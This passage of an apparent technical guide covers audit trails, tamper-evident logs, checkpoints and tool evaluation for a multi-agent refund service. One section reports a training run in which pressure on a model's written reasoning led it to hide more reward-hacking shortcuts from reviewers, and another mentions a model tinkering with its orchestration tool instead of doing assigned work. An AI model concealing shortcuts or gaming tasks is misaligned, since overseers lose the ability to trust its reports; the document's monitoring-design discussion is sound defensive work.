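| 10 | 10:20:07 | 5 | Payments agent orders the refund again | Paid |
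| 11 | 10:20:12 | 1 | Orchestrator hands over to the email agent | Accepted |
| 12 | 10:20:18 | 11 | Email agent writes to the customer | Sent |

The prototype's log would contain only the six successful tool calls. Event 7, the blocked attempt, is harmless here. But if the payments agent had followed it with two refunds of $125, it would be the best evidence that the agent had split the payment to avoid the approval rule.

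The log should record the outcome of event 9 as "no reply", not "failed". The payment company may have sent the money and then lost the connection, so the payments agent has to check before it tries again. If the log listed event 9 as a failure and the customer received $500, an auditor would start by looking in the wrong place.

In Yu's design for an audit trail, software writes one entry before each action and another when the action finishes or fails. If the service crashes during a payment, the first entry survives. Details are still easy to leave out. The error entry in Yu's sample code, for example, records the action and the error message but leaves the time and the session at their default values, so nobody could tell which request the failed call belonged to.

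A gap in the record is ambiguous too. If an approval is missing, either nobody gave one or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest that systems may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. If a "waiting for approval" entry had nothing after it, the accountant would at least know where to look.

### Why agents shouldn't write their own records

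An agent's log of its own actions comes from the same model whose conduct is in question, so although it would probably be right most of the time, it could repeat the model's mistakes. If the orchestrator wrongly concludes from a customer's email that the finance team agreed to a refund, its log will record that agreement as a fact. The agent also can't see some relevant information, such as what was on Petrie's screen when she approved.

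The enforcement point has the exact arguments because it passes them on, and it can write its entry without the agent's cooperation. Aegis, the enforcement point that Nian and colleagues tested, stores each call's full arguments, output, time and policy decision. It also records whether the call was allowed, blocked, pending or approved. But it records which agent made the call more reliably than it records the chain of authority above that agent. The refund service can fill that gap by having the enforcement point read the run and the parent event from the agent's signed token, which the agent can't alter.

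Handoffs are messages between agents and don't reach any outside system, so events 2, 5 and 11 will be missing from the audit trail unless the shop also sends those messages through the enforcement point.

The enforcement point can't record a call that bypasses it. The shop should therefore store the payment company's credential there, where the agents can't access it, so that the company rejects any direct call from a payments agent.

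### Joining the events of one run

All twelve events share the run identifier 4630. Ordinary software creates the identifier when the customer's message arrives, before any model reads the message, and includes it in every token issued for that request. The service receives about 83 requests an hour, and some wait all morning for approval, so an auditor couldn't separate the runs by time alone. No agent should be able to choose the identifier, because the agent could then file a payment under another customer's request.

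The parent events turn the list into a tree, so an auditor can trace the payment back to the orchestrator's handoff (event 5) and then to the customer's message (event 1). A customer number on every event also lets a reviewer find refunds to the same person across separate runs.

### What OpenTelemetry covers

Builders can take some of these fields from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software produces about its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation with a start and an end. Spans from the same run share a trace identifier and point to their parents, much like the events above.

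OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define standard names for the data in an AI agent's spans. They include fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation and the model. They distinguish the requested model from the one that answered, which is useful because a request for "gpt-4" may go to a particular dated version. A later copy of the page has separate span types for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool.

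The conventions suit debugging better than auditing. Recording the text of the model's instructions and messages is optional and off by default. A shop that accepts the defaults will know that the orchestrator called a model but not what text the model received. The conventions also allow sampling, where a system keeps only a fraction of its traces to save space. If the shop kept one trace in ten, it would have no record of 90% of its refunds. The fields for creating an agent don't include a human sponsor, so the shop should expect to add its own fields for the sponsor, the rule and the approval.

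The field names in OpenTelemetry's AI conventions may still change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. In version 1.37, for example, "gen_ai.provider.name" replaced "gen_ai.system". OpenTelemetry advises existing tools not to switch to the new names by default, so both are in use. An auditor who searches a year of records for only the new name could miss every agent that still uses the old one.

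*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its AI conventions into their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August the repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release. A young orchestration tool may not support the conventions at all, because connecting each framework takes a lot of engineering time. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) describes a test of whether a team of agents can do much of that work while engineers review the plan and the code.

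The conventions are still worth using because no other tool can read a private format. But the shop should copy the values it needs into an audit record whose field names it controls, and note which version of the conventions the values came from.

### Making changes detectable

So far, anyone with database access could edit the record undetected. A hash chain makes edits detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 always gives the same short fingerprint for the same text, and nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

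Let e(i) be the i-th entry in the log, H the hash function and h(0) a fixed starting value. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

The second hash is then

h(2) = H(h(1), e(2)) = H(H(h(0), e(1)), e(2))

and so on, which means that the latest hash depends on every entry so far and on their order.

Suppose the $250 went to an employee's own card, and the employee later edits entry 10 to read "original card". An auditor checks the log by recomputing each hash and comparing it with the stored one. The table shows the results, using invented hashes cut to four characters.

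| | Employee edits entry 10 | Also replaces hash 10 | Also replaces hashes 11 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 10 | Stored a7f0, computed 3b92 | Match | Match |
| Entry 11 | Match | Stored e846, computed d05d | Match |
| Entry 12 | Match | Match | Match |
| Final hash | 91cc | 91cc | 2e67 |

Each repair moves the mismatch one entry further along, until the employee has replaced every later hash and the log shows no mismatch. But the final hash must still differ from the original, because otherwise different inputs would have produced the same hash at some entry from 10 onwards.

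For simplicity, this chain contains one run. The production chain should include every event in the service, across all requests, so that deleting all the records of a refund would break it.

### Signatures and outside copies

A laptop can recompute a day's hashes in about a second, so the chain alone won't stop an employee who understands it from altering the log. Digital signatures will stop most such employees. The enforcement point signs each new hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The employee can compute new hashes but can't sign them, as long as the log's administrators don't also have the key.

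Nian and colleagues rank this protection on an integrity scale from 0 to 3. Level 1 is append-only storage, where nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 is a hash chain, and level 3, which Aegis reaches, adds signatures. They found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed. One of those, by Ojewale and colleagues, covers events such as model training and deployment, not an agent's tool calls.

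A signed log is less helpful when the dispute is with the operator who keeps it. The operator owns the signing key, so it can rewrite the chain, sign the new version and present it as the original. Nian and colleagues write that signatures let outsiders verify records without relying on the original system. Outsiders can confirm whose key signed the log, but they can't tell whether an earlier version existed.

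The shop can deal with this by sending the latest hash to someone it doesn't control, which engineers call anchoring. Every hour, for example, the service could email its accountant the number of the latest event and its hash. The hash reveals nothing about customers. In March, the accountant recomputes the chain up to that event and compares the result with the email. If the shop has changed any earlier entry, the two won't match. The accountant can also use the event number to check whether entries are missing from the end of the log, which would otherwise look like a valid, shorter chain.

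With hourly emails, the shop could still rewrite up to an hour of events, or about 500 tool calls, before anyone outside had a copy of the hash. The accountant also has to keep the emails and refuse any "corrected" hash that arrives later. Sending the same email to the shop's bank would help if the accountant were careless or too friendly with the shop.

### False and missing entries

None of this guarantees that an entry is true. If a trainee approves a refund with Petrie's login, the chain will preserve the false entry "approved by Joan Petrie". The model name recorded for the payments agent may also be wrong, because the enforcement point copies it from other software and can't check it.

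Missing entries are just as hard to detect from the log. Suppose a developer uses an old password for the payment company to send a refund from a laptop. The refund bypasses the enforcement point, so it never enters the chain, and every hash and signature remains valid.

The payment company's own statement would reveal it. Each refund on the statement should match one event in the trail, with the same amount and reference, and the shop can check this every night. The comparison works because the shop can't edit the company's records. The email provider may have a similar log of sent messages. For reads of the order database, the only second record is probably one the shop also controls, so an auditor should give it less weight.

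### What full records cost

The event records take up very little space. If each one is 5 KB, then

12,000 tool calls × 5 KB = 60 MB a day

The three handoffs in each request add another 30 MB. Full copies of everything the models read are much larger. Suppose the four agents consult a model ten times per request, with 200 KB of text each time, or roughly 50,000 tokens:

20,000 model inputs × 200 KB = 4 GB a day

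That is about 1.5 TB a year, compared with 22 GB for the tool calls. It would still fit on one ordinary disk, so cost is a weak reason to throw the inputs away.

Much of the text is also repeated, because each input includes the agent's instructions, the refund policy and the descriptions of its tools. The shop can store each distinct piece once and put only its hash in the event. If 180 KB of each input is repeated text, the new material comes to 400 MB a day. An auditor can still rebuild any input if the record lists the pieces in order.

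A hash lets an auditor confirm that a copy of a text is genuine, but it can't replace the text if nobody kept a copy. In the earlier toaster mix-up, an auditor couldn't tell from a hash of the records agent's answer that the answer was about a toaster.

### Privacy and deletion

Privacy is a stronger reason to keep less. The inputs contain names, addresses and whatever customers write, which might include a description of a burn from a faulty coffee machine. Every copy can leak, and a log that many engineers search is more exposed than the order database. EU data protection law also gives people the right to have their data deleted in some circumstances.

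Deleting a customer's address from an entry in the hash chain changes the entry and breaks every check after it. The usual solution is to store personal details outside the chain and put only a hash of them in the entry. The shop can then delete the details, and the chain remains valid.

A plain hash of an email address isn't safe, though, because a laptop can hash a million known addresses in about a second and look for a match. The software should generate a random secret for each refund and hash it together with the address. Once the shop deletes the secret, nobody can recover the address by hashing guesses.

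The same method lets an auditor check one of the shop's rules, that a confirmation must go to the address on the order, even after the shop has deleted the addresses. The enforcement point uses the same secret to hash the address on the order and the address the email agent used, and stores both results. If they match, the email went to the right address, though the auditor has to trust that the enforcement point hashed the real ones. While the shop still has the secret, it can test an address against the hashes, so it should treat them as personal data. Nian and colleagues mention cryptographic commitments, of which this is a simple kind, as another plausible way to reconcile auditing with privacy.

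Redaction is cheaper, but someone has to predict what an auditor will need. Software that replaces every card number with "[card]" would hide the employee's theft, because the employee's card and the customer's would look identical.

As a reasonable compromise, the refund service could keep event records for as long as its accounts and any legal minimum require, and full model inputs for 90 days. It could keep the inputs longer for refunds over $200, blocked attempts and open complaints. At 4 GB a day, 90 days of inputs come to 360 GB. If a customer first complains about a $40 refund after 90 days, staff will have only the event records to answer from.

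### Recorded reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Yu's audit trail includes this reasoning to help explain why an agent did something, and Khan and colleagues want systems to log an agent's goals, plans and confidence. The text can be very useful to an investigator, though it may not give the real reason for an action. For example, finding "the customer wants a refund for the toaster" in the orchestrator's reasoning could take an investigator most of the way to the error.

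A model's written reasoning is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong than that something did. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, separate from Google's production models, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well on a task without doing it properly, became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

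If the 26% rise reflects actual shortcuts, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is evidence that the pressure caused the change.

Suppose 100 of the shop's 2,000 daily requests involved a shortcut, such as skipping the check on the original payment. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would miss 11 of them at the first rate and 36 at the second. These rates can't be applied directly to a refund service, because they come from one small run on different tasks. The shop also doesn't know which rate is closer to that of its own models, because it buys them and can't inspect how the supplier trained them.

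Even at the end of the run, nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts appeared in its reasoning, so a reviewer who read it would still catch many problems. The reviewer should investigate any shortcut that appears there, but shouldn't close an investigation just because none does. The reviewer can look for event 6 to find out whether the payments agent skipped the check.

The shop should store the reasoning next to the event, label it as the model's own account, and never use it to fill in the rule or the approval. If the orchestrator wrote "finance has approved this" but the trail has no approval event, the shop should treat the refund as unapproved.

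## Recording, inspecting and restoring system state

The audit trail lists what each agent did. To judge whether an action made sense, an auditor also needs to know the system's state at that moment. The service needs the same information to resume after a crash.

### Where the refund service keeps its state

| State | Example | Where it lives |
|---|---|---|
| Progress of each run | Request 4630 has passed its checks and is waiting for approval | The orchestration tool's database |
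| Working text | The messages and tool results for request 4630 | The same database |
| Pending approvals | $250 on order 9034, waiting for Joan Petrie | The approval queue |
| Shared memory | Notes that agents keep from one request to the next | A separate memory store |
| Settings | Refund policy 6, prompt 14, each agent's permissions | Version-controlled files |
| Business records | Order 9034, version 7 | The order database |
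| Money and messages | Whether the $250 has left | The payment company and the email provider |

The shop can restore everything in this table except the last row.

Suppose the refund policy allows 30 days, and in March an auditor finds that the service refunded a $60 blender 45 days after delivery. The audit trail contains the customer's message, the order lookup, the handoffs and the payment, but nothing that explains the decision. The cause was a note in shared memory saying that "recent orders" means the last 60 days. A marketing employee had told the orchestrator this while planning a sale, and somebody deleted the note in February.

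If the shop still has the full model inputs, the auditor can find the note there. But the inputs contain only what the model received. If the memory also held a fraud warning about this customer and the orchestrator's search failed to return it, an auditor who had only the inputs would conclude that no warning existed.

The state at any moment is the starting state plus every change since. A system can therefore save the state itself from time to time, or save the changes and rebuild the state from them.

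### Periodic checkpoints

LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents, saves snapshots of a system's state, called checkpoints. According to *Checkpointers*, documentation from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, it saves one after every "super-step", a round in which all the steps due at that point run. A chain of two steps produces four checkpoints: one before the input, one with the input and one after each step. Each checkpoint includes the current values, the steps due next, the time, and any errors or questions waiting for a person.

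An auditor can read LangGraph's state snapshots almost directly. If an operator edits the state by hand, LangGraph adds a new snapshot labelled "update" and keeps the original. The documented fields don't include the operator's name, so the shop running the system has to add it.

The snapshots cover one run. LangChain provides a separate "store" for information that agents share across runs, which is where the 60-day note would be. The shop also has to keep a history of that store to be able to explain the blender refund.

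LangGraph's snapshots take up a lot of space because, by default, each one saves every value in full. For a run of n steps that each add k kilobytes, they take about k × n(n + 1)/2 kilobytes, compared with kn for the changes alone. For a refund with 12 steps of 10 KB (illustrative figures), the snapshots take 780 KB instead of 120 KB, or about 1.6 GB a day for the whole service. An option that stores only the changes is in beta. LangChain also suggests pruning old checkpoints, but the shop should first decide how far back an auditor may need to look.

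The timing of each save matters too. The Python version of LangGraph, on its strictest setting, finishes writing each snapshot before the next step starts. In the JavaScript version, the next step can start before the write finishes even on that setting, according to the JavaScript edition of LangChain's *Checkpointers*. If the service crashes before the first save, the request looks as if it had never arrived. LangChain recommends recording its arrival somewhere else, and the audit trail can do this if it logs the request before the run begins.

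### Event histories

Temporal, a system for running long jobs that must survive crashes, keeps a history of events. A developer divides each job into a workflow, which sets the order of the steps, and activities, which interact with external systems. The example in Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* is a pizza order. The workflow adds up the price, an activity looks up the distance to the customer, the workflow waits 30 minutes, and another activity sends the bill. Temporal's server stores the result of each activity.

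If the machine running the workflow crashes, another one reruns the workflow code from the start with the original input. When the code calls an activity that has already finished, Temporal supplies the stored result instead of running the activity again. By the time the code reaches the point of the crash, its variables have the same values as before.

Replay requires a deterministic workflow, meaning that the same input always leads to the same requests in the same order. In Temporal's example of a workflow that breaks this rule, the code draws a random number and waits four hours if it is 50 or more. The first draw is 84, so the history contains a timer. During the replay the draw is 14, so the code skips the timer, and the replay fails because the code's requests no longer match the history. A model's choice of next step can vary in the same way, so model calls belong in activities, where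 Temporal records their results. Changes to the workflow code can cause the same mismatch, so developers have to manage versions while old runs are still in progress.

| | Checkpoints (LangGraph) | Event history (Temporal) |
|---|---|---|
| What it saves | The run's state after each round of steps | The activities requested and their results |
| Main cost | Storage | Deterministic code, with old versions kept |
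| Easy for an auditor to see | What the run held at a given step | The order of activities and what each returned |
| Harder to see | Changes within a step | Calculations inside the workflow, such as the pizza total |

An auditor has to run the old code against the event history to see those calculations. The shop can also combine Temporal and LangGraph. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* needs only LangGraph's in-memory checkpoints, because Temporal handles recovery. Those checkpoints vanish when the process ends, so an auditor would depend on the event history.

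With either design, the shop should add a hash of each snapshot or finished history to the audit trail, so an auditor can detect later edits.

### Replay with recorded outputs

In Temporal, "replay" means reusing the recorded results, whereas in LangGraph it means starting from an old snapshot and running the later steps again, including model calls and requests to other systems. An auditor who replayed the toaster mix-up in LangGraph might see the service correctly refund $40 for the kettle and conclude that it had never made a mistake. The replay would also send the customer another $40 unless someone had disconnected the service from the payment company.

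To establish what happened in January, a replay has to use the model outputs recorded then. Rerunning the model may not reproduce them, even with its temperature set to zero so that it always picks the most likely next word. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that rounding differences in graphics chips can still change the text. Fresh runs are useful for estimating how common the error is. If the shop repeats the request 100 times on test systems and the mix-up occurs 8 times, a rough estimate of the error rate is 8%.

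### Paying twice after a crash

Suppose the service saves a checkpoint just after the payments agent confirms that nobody has refunded the kettle.

1. The payments agent orders the $40 refund.
2. The payment company sends the money.
3. The service crashes before it records the result.
4. The service restarts from the checkpoint, in which the refund is still due.
5. The payments agent orders the refund again, and the customer ends up with $80.

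The check for an earlier refund doesn't help, because the service resumes after the check and doesn't run it again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes the same failure in LangGraph, using an invoice that has been paid although the system's internal state is still from before the payment. Temporal can fail in the same way, because it can reuse a result only if the result was saved in its history. Recording the refund as paid before sending it doesn't solve the problem either, because a crash between the two steps leaves the shop with a record of a refund it never sent.

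The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique reference that the shop sends with the payment. If the payment company receives the same key again, it returns the original result and doesn't send the money again. LangChain recommends using these keys or checking for an existing result before retrying.

Both attempts must use the same key, so a model shouldn't generate it. Zheng and colleagues tested an agent that generated a reference for each bank transfer. After a crash and a restore, it generated a new one, and the simulated bank paid twice in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 trials without a restore. The test was small and used one model, Qwen3-32B, but any agent that writes a new reference after a restore will have this problem. The shop's own software should create the key from the authorised refund ("4417-refund-1", for example) and save it before the first attempt. A second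 legitimate refund would get a new key.

A framework may also repeat work it has already saved. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) killed a LangGraph 1.2.9 process after it had saved a task's result. On restart, LangGraph ran the task again, contrary to LangChain's documentation. Khan also had several processes answer the same approval request at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action every time. If two of the shop's servers picked up Petrie's approval together, each could send $250.

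Khan's solution makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before it acts, so only one can proceed. He is promoting his own repair software, and his test code was still private in August 2026, so a builder should repeat the tests on whichever version they install. A stable payment key would also stop the second $250 payment, because both servers would send the same key.

### Who may read state, and who may change it

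| Role | May read | May change |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The part of the state that their current task needs | Their own working notes; they propose any other change |
| Operators | Runs in progress and settings | A run's progress, through a tool that records their name and reason |
| Approvers | The pending action and the records behind it | Only the outcome of the approval |
| Auditors | Past and present state, settings and the audit trail | Nothing |

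Operators need limits because they often have the most access. An operator who can write to the approval queue can approve a refund without Petrie, so Petrie's decisions should carry a signature that the operator can't produce.

Auditors should use an account that the database itself blocks from writing. Otherwise an auditor could change something by accident, and the business being audited could blame the auditor for any discrepancy. LangGraph's ordinary interface is a poor choice for audits because the same snapshot reference that retrieves an old state can also start a replay. It is safer to give the auditor a copy of the database that the live service never reads.

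In LangGraph, a single query with no run identifier lists the snapshots of every run. This is convenient for auditors, but it means the agents should not have the database password. The shop should also record what auditors read, because the state includes customers' messages and addresses.

### Pausing, rolling back and compensating

If the payments agent refunds $400 for the $40 kettle, an operator can pause the service so that no new steps start and the state stays as it is. This prevents another wrong refund but doesn't reverse the first. Tokens also expire and customers write again during a pause, so the service has to recheck its tokens and look for new messages before it resumes.

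Rolling back returns the shop's own state to an earlier checkpoint. That would fix a bad note in shared memory, but here it would make things worse, because the shop's records would show the kettle as unpaid while the customer had $400.

A rollback can also make a used approval usable again. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to the moment it received the approval, then uses the same approval to delete another customer's data. Both attempts at reuse succeeded when the server checked only the approval's signature, but the server rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used approvals. The shop should therefore store used approvals, payment keys and the audit trail where a rollback can't affect them.

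Compensating means taking a new action to offset the old one, such as asking the customer to return $360 and sending a corrected email. This may fail, because the customer can refuse. The new action also needs its own authorisation and an entry in the trail linked to the original payment. If the shop edited the original entry to read "$40", an auditor could no longer match it to the payment company's statement.

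### When one user's state affects another

In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied accidents like the 60-day note in agents that serve several people and keep what they learn. They wrote 34 conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. In their opening example, a user counting hospital patients defines "last year" as the past 12 months. Another user later asks for last year's count, meaning the calendar year, but the agent applies the first user's definition and returns 2 instead of 0.

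Yang and colleagues tested two systems, both running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records by writing code, and keeps past solutions as examples. MURMUR works in a simulated Slack workspace and keeps everyone's conversations. They paired each personal convention with up to three related tasks from other users, all of which the agent got right without the convention, and ran each pair three times. They also tested a cleaning step, in which a model rewrote each interaction before storage to remove personal conventions.

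| Test | Tasks affected | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III hospital data | 60% | 41% |
| EHRAgent, eICU hospital data | 71% | 33% |
| MURMUR, Slack | 57% | 6% |

Cleaning worked well on conversations, but with EHRAgent it could delete a sentence about rounding costs and leave the rounding in the stored code, which the agent then copied. Many of the errors were also hard to notice. In the eICU test without cleaning, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers, which a user would notice. With MIMIC-III, 41% of the failures were missing answers.

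These rates overstate the risk in ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to cause errors and tested them on related tasks. But the problem isn't limited to GPT-4o. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* tested 20 models for similar contamination and found all of them susceptible, at rates from 20% to 100%.

Shared memory can also disclose one customer's details to another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which searches of a memory containing everyone's entries caused such leaks. Keeping separate stores, filtering by owner, or checking who owned the results each prevented leaks through these searches.

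*Always-On Agents* (2026) offers the more general rule that a write to shared state may keep or narrow the information's scope but must never silently widen it. Under this rule, the 60-day note would have applied only to the marketing employee's sale unless a named person extended it. The refund service could probably avoid the problem by not letting agents write to shared memory. Standing rules belong in the refund policy, which Petrie signs.

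### One component that changes everything

A stricter approach is to let only one component change the shared state. In Agentic Redux, the design described in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, a supervising agent accepts or refuses the other agents' proposals. The paper illustrates the need for this with a $100,000 budget from which one agent can spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Each sees only its own part of the state, so both may spend at the same time and bring the total to $105,000.

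The supervisor, called the "meta-agent", sees the whole state and handles one proposal at a time. It works out the state that the change would produce and checks it against a list of rules, stopping at the first failure. This check is ordinary code, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. With s as the current state and ŝ as the proposed one,

next state = ŝ if every rule holds for ŝ, and s otherwise

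The paper's main theorem is that if the starting state obeys the rules, every later state does too, regardless of what the agents propose or in what order. A second theorem is that every decision adds exactly one permanent entry to the log.

The shop might have a rule that the total refunded on an order can't exceed the price paid. If the kettle's buyer had already received $40, the meta-agent would refuse the marketing team's extra $25 for the same order.

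In the paper's overview, the log entry for each accepted change includes the new state, but the formal definition of an entry includes only an identifier, the time, the outcome, the proposed action and any rule that failed. An auditor with only those fields would have to rebuild the state by applying the accepted actions in order, and would also need the starting state and the code.

The main theorem assumes a valid starting state and one proposal at a time. It doesn't cover whether the rules express what the shop wants, and the meta-agent enforces a badly written rule as strictly as a good one. The proofs also don't cover the recording of outside events, which other software handles. If a crash leaves a sent refund recorded as unsent, the meta-agent can approve it again without breaking any rule, so payments still need unique keys to prevent duplicates.

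The design allows only one change at a time. This would slow the refund service little, because 12,000 tool calls a day is about one every seven seconds. Human decisions would slow it more, because the proofs assume that all other activity stops when a rule requires a person to decide, so that the person is judging the current state. Reviewing large refunds takes eight hours a day, and the whole service would stop for that time even if Petrie started each review immediately. The shop could pause only the affected request and recheck the state's version before paying, but the proofs don't cover that arrangement.

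The person can also override a rule, as long as the decision goes into the log in the standard format. The guarantee then holds only if the override leaves every rule satisfied. The proofs don't guarantee that any work gets done, and they would still hold for a meta-agent that refused every refund. They also don't cover the confidentiality of the log, so the shop has to control access to it separately.

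## Evaluating an orchestration tool before version 1.0

The shop could write its own software to assign work, save state and queue approvals, or adopt an existing orchestration tool. Many of these tools are less than a year old. Gas Town and Symphony, both released in 2026, coordinate agents that write software, so the shop might use either to maintain the refund service's code. Paperclip, also from 2026, coordinates agents that do a company's everyday work, so it could in principle run the refund service itself.

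### What a version number promises

Many software projects number their releases by the rules in Preston-Werner's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*. A version has three numbers, such as 1.4.2. Developers raise the last number when they fix a bug, the middle one when they add a feature without breaking existing uses, and the first when they make a change that breaks existing uses. While the first number is 0, anything may change at any time. Version 1.0.0 defines the public API, meaning the commands and data formats that other software can rely on.

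A pre-1.0 tool is one whose makers have not yet promised a stable interface, as shown by a 0.x version number or a label such as "preview". That promise covers only the interface, so a tool at version 1.0 can still lose data, contain a serious security flaw or have no maintainers by next year. Its makers could also drop the approver's name from the log in version 1.3 without breaking that promise, if they never declared the log format part of the public API.

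Even an upgrade that counts as compatible can stop a service. Gas Town 1.2.0, released in May 2026, requires version 2.0.7 or newer of its database, Dolt, and will not run with versions of its task tracker, Beads, newer than 1.0.4. Semantic versioning treats a change of dependencies as compatible if the public API stays the same, so 1.2.0 was a reasonable number for this release.

The makers also decide when a tool is ready for 1.0.0. As a rough guide, Preston-Werner says software should probably already be at 1.0.0 if people use it in production, if they have come to depend on a stable API, or if its makers worry a lot about backward compatibility. Gas Town went from 0.13.0 to 1.0.0 in April, three months after its launch. Multica, another tool for teams of agents, reached 0.13.0 on 25 November, according to Releasebot's *Multica Release Notes* (2026). These version numbers don't show which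 of the two tools is safer.

Paperclip numbers its releases by date. Version 2026.609.0, for example, came out on 9 June, as Nobile (2026) notes. The first number will change every January whether or not anything breaks, so it doesn't indicate compatibility. Symphony is the most plainly labelled of the three, as OpenAI calls it a "low-key engineering preview" for trusted environments, according to All Things How.

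### Start with the worst credible failure

Before looking at features, the shop should write down the worst thing the tool could plausibly cause and estimate its cost. If Paperclip ran the refund service, an agent might get the payment company's credential and send refunds that nobody approved. The payments agent's account has a limit of $1,000 per payment, so one refund a minute from midnight to 8 a.m. could cost up to $480,000 (illustrative, like all the shop's numbers).

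With Gas Town or Symphony, the harm would happen more slowly. An agent might merge a change into the live code that removes the check on refunds over $200. If no automatic test covers that check, everything would appear to work. The managers normally turn down 20 large refunds a day, so at $250 each the shop would lose $5,000 a day until somebody noticed.

Writing this down first shortens the evaluation by showing which evidence matters. For both failures, the shop needs to know where the tool keeps credentials and who can approve what, while the quality of the dashboard hardly matters. If the worst failure is a wasted afternoon, the shop can skip most of what follows and try the tool.

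### Read the history before the feature list

Gas Town's release history is a good reason not to rely on the version label. The tool's creator, software engineer and blogger Steve Yegge, announced version 1.0.0 on 3 April. His announcement, *Gas Town*, describes weeks of "massive data loss" and a supervising agent that killed other agents in the middle of their work. Yegge wrote that these problems were over and that the tool had been stable for many weeks. The release notes for 1.0.0 also claim "production stability" after 14 earlier releases.

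But the same announcement said that Gas Town had largely been in maintenance mode for more than a month, and that Yegge was steering users towards a successor, Gas City. By May he had moved all his own work there, according to *Welcome to Gas City* (Yegge, 2026). A team that had waited for 1.0.0 would therefore have adopted Gas Town just as its creator was leaving it. In August, *The Shape of Things to Come* (Yegge, 2026) reported that Gas Town had "effectively burned down" because a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, kept trying to adjust Gas Town instead of starting on real work. Yegge now uses a private tool and has given up on building reusable ones.

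Other people have kept Gas Town going. In *Steve's Press*, Yegge lists a New Stack article from 19 May about the general release of a hosted version by the company Kilo. In June, the open-source project published version 1.2.1, which reverted three earlier fixes. A few reverts aren't alarming in themselves, since they may show that maintainers are catching their own mistakes.

It is harder to find out who those maintainers are. The GitHub page of Gas Town Hall, the organisation behind the project, lists no public members, though members can choose to stay hidden. In May, one of the official download channels was out of date because the project was still settling who had permission to publish there. The release notes for 1.0.0 give an installation command for a package under Anthropic's name, but the project's README, its main instruction page, gives one under Gas Town's. Anyone who copies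 the wrong command might install nothing or install somebody else's software.

Gas City, the successor, has also had problems. In *gascity v0.15.0*, the maintainers told users of older versions to expect migration work, which a 0.x version number allows. They released *gascity v1.1.0* after an acceptance test failed in the project's automated system and then passed on a local rerun. They replaced Gas City 1.3.0 with 1.3.1 because 1.3.0 used a version of Beads with a data-corruption bug. Both Gas City and Beads were past 1.0 by then. The maintainers disclosed all this, which counts in their favour, and a project with no such notes may have had similar problems without disclosing them.

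The same caution applies to security advisories, the public notices of flaws. Gas Town's *Security Policy* page showed none in July 2026, yet the 1.0.0 release notes mention a fix for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. Three months after the announcement of production stability, the policy still listed only version 0.1.x as supported and called Gas Town "experimental software".

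Paperclip has published security advisories, including one for a flaw that CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41679* gives the maximum severity score of 10.0. Before version 2026.416.0, an attacker with no login could take over any installation reachable over the network in its "authenticated" mode with default settings, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-41679*. OSV's *CVE-2026-41208* describes another flaw, which let someone who controlled an agent's credential run commands on the server. Version 2026.416.0 fixed both.

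Judging by its number, that release dates from 16 April. The Argus Report's *PaperclipAI hits 43K stars as teams deploy 'zero-human companies'* reported that Paperclip had 43,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub three weeks after its launch in early March, so tens of thousands of people had starred it before the fix. Stars are also a poor guide to Gas Town, which has 17,800 to Gas City's 1,200, although Gas Town's creator left it for Gas City. The Argus Report also describes Paperclip's developer as pseudonymous, so the shop should find out which legal entity, if any, would sign a support contract.

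Symphony has less history to review. OpenAI announced it on 27 April 2026 in *Uma especificação open source para orquestração do Codex* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026). It is mainly a written specification from which anyone can build a working tool, with one example implementation. To find ambiguities in the specification, the team had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, implement it in five other programming languages. An organization that builds its own version gets a clear design but must maintain the software itself.

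These histories show how young tools go wrong, but three projects aren't enough to estimate a failure rate, and neither are the two teams in the study by Pan and colleagues that dropped an outside framework.

### Five tests

Reading about a tool can be enough to rule it out, but it can't show that the tool works. In Khan's crash test, for instance, LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated a task that, according to its documentation, it would not repeat. The shop should run its own tests on a copy of the refund service, using invented customers and the payment company's test mode.

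| Test | What to do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in mid-task | Kill the tool after the payments agent orders a refund and before the reply arrives, then restart it | One payment, and a record of the missing reply |
| Upgrade with work in progress | Leave a $250 refund waiting for Joan Petrie, install the next version, then let her approve | The refund goes through once, with the original request and her approval both on record |
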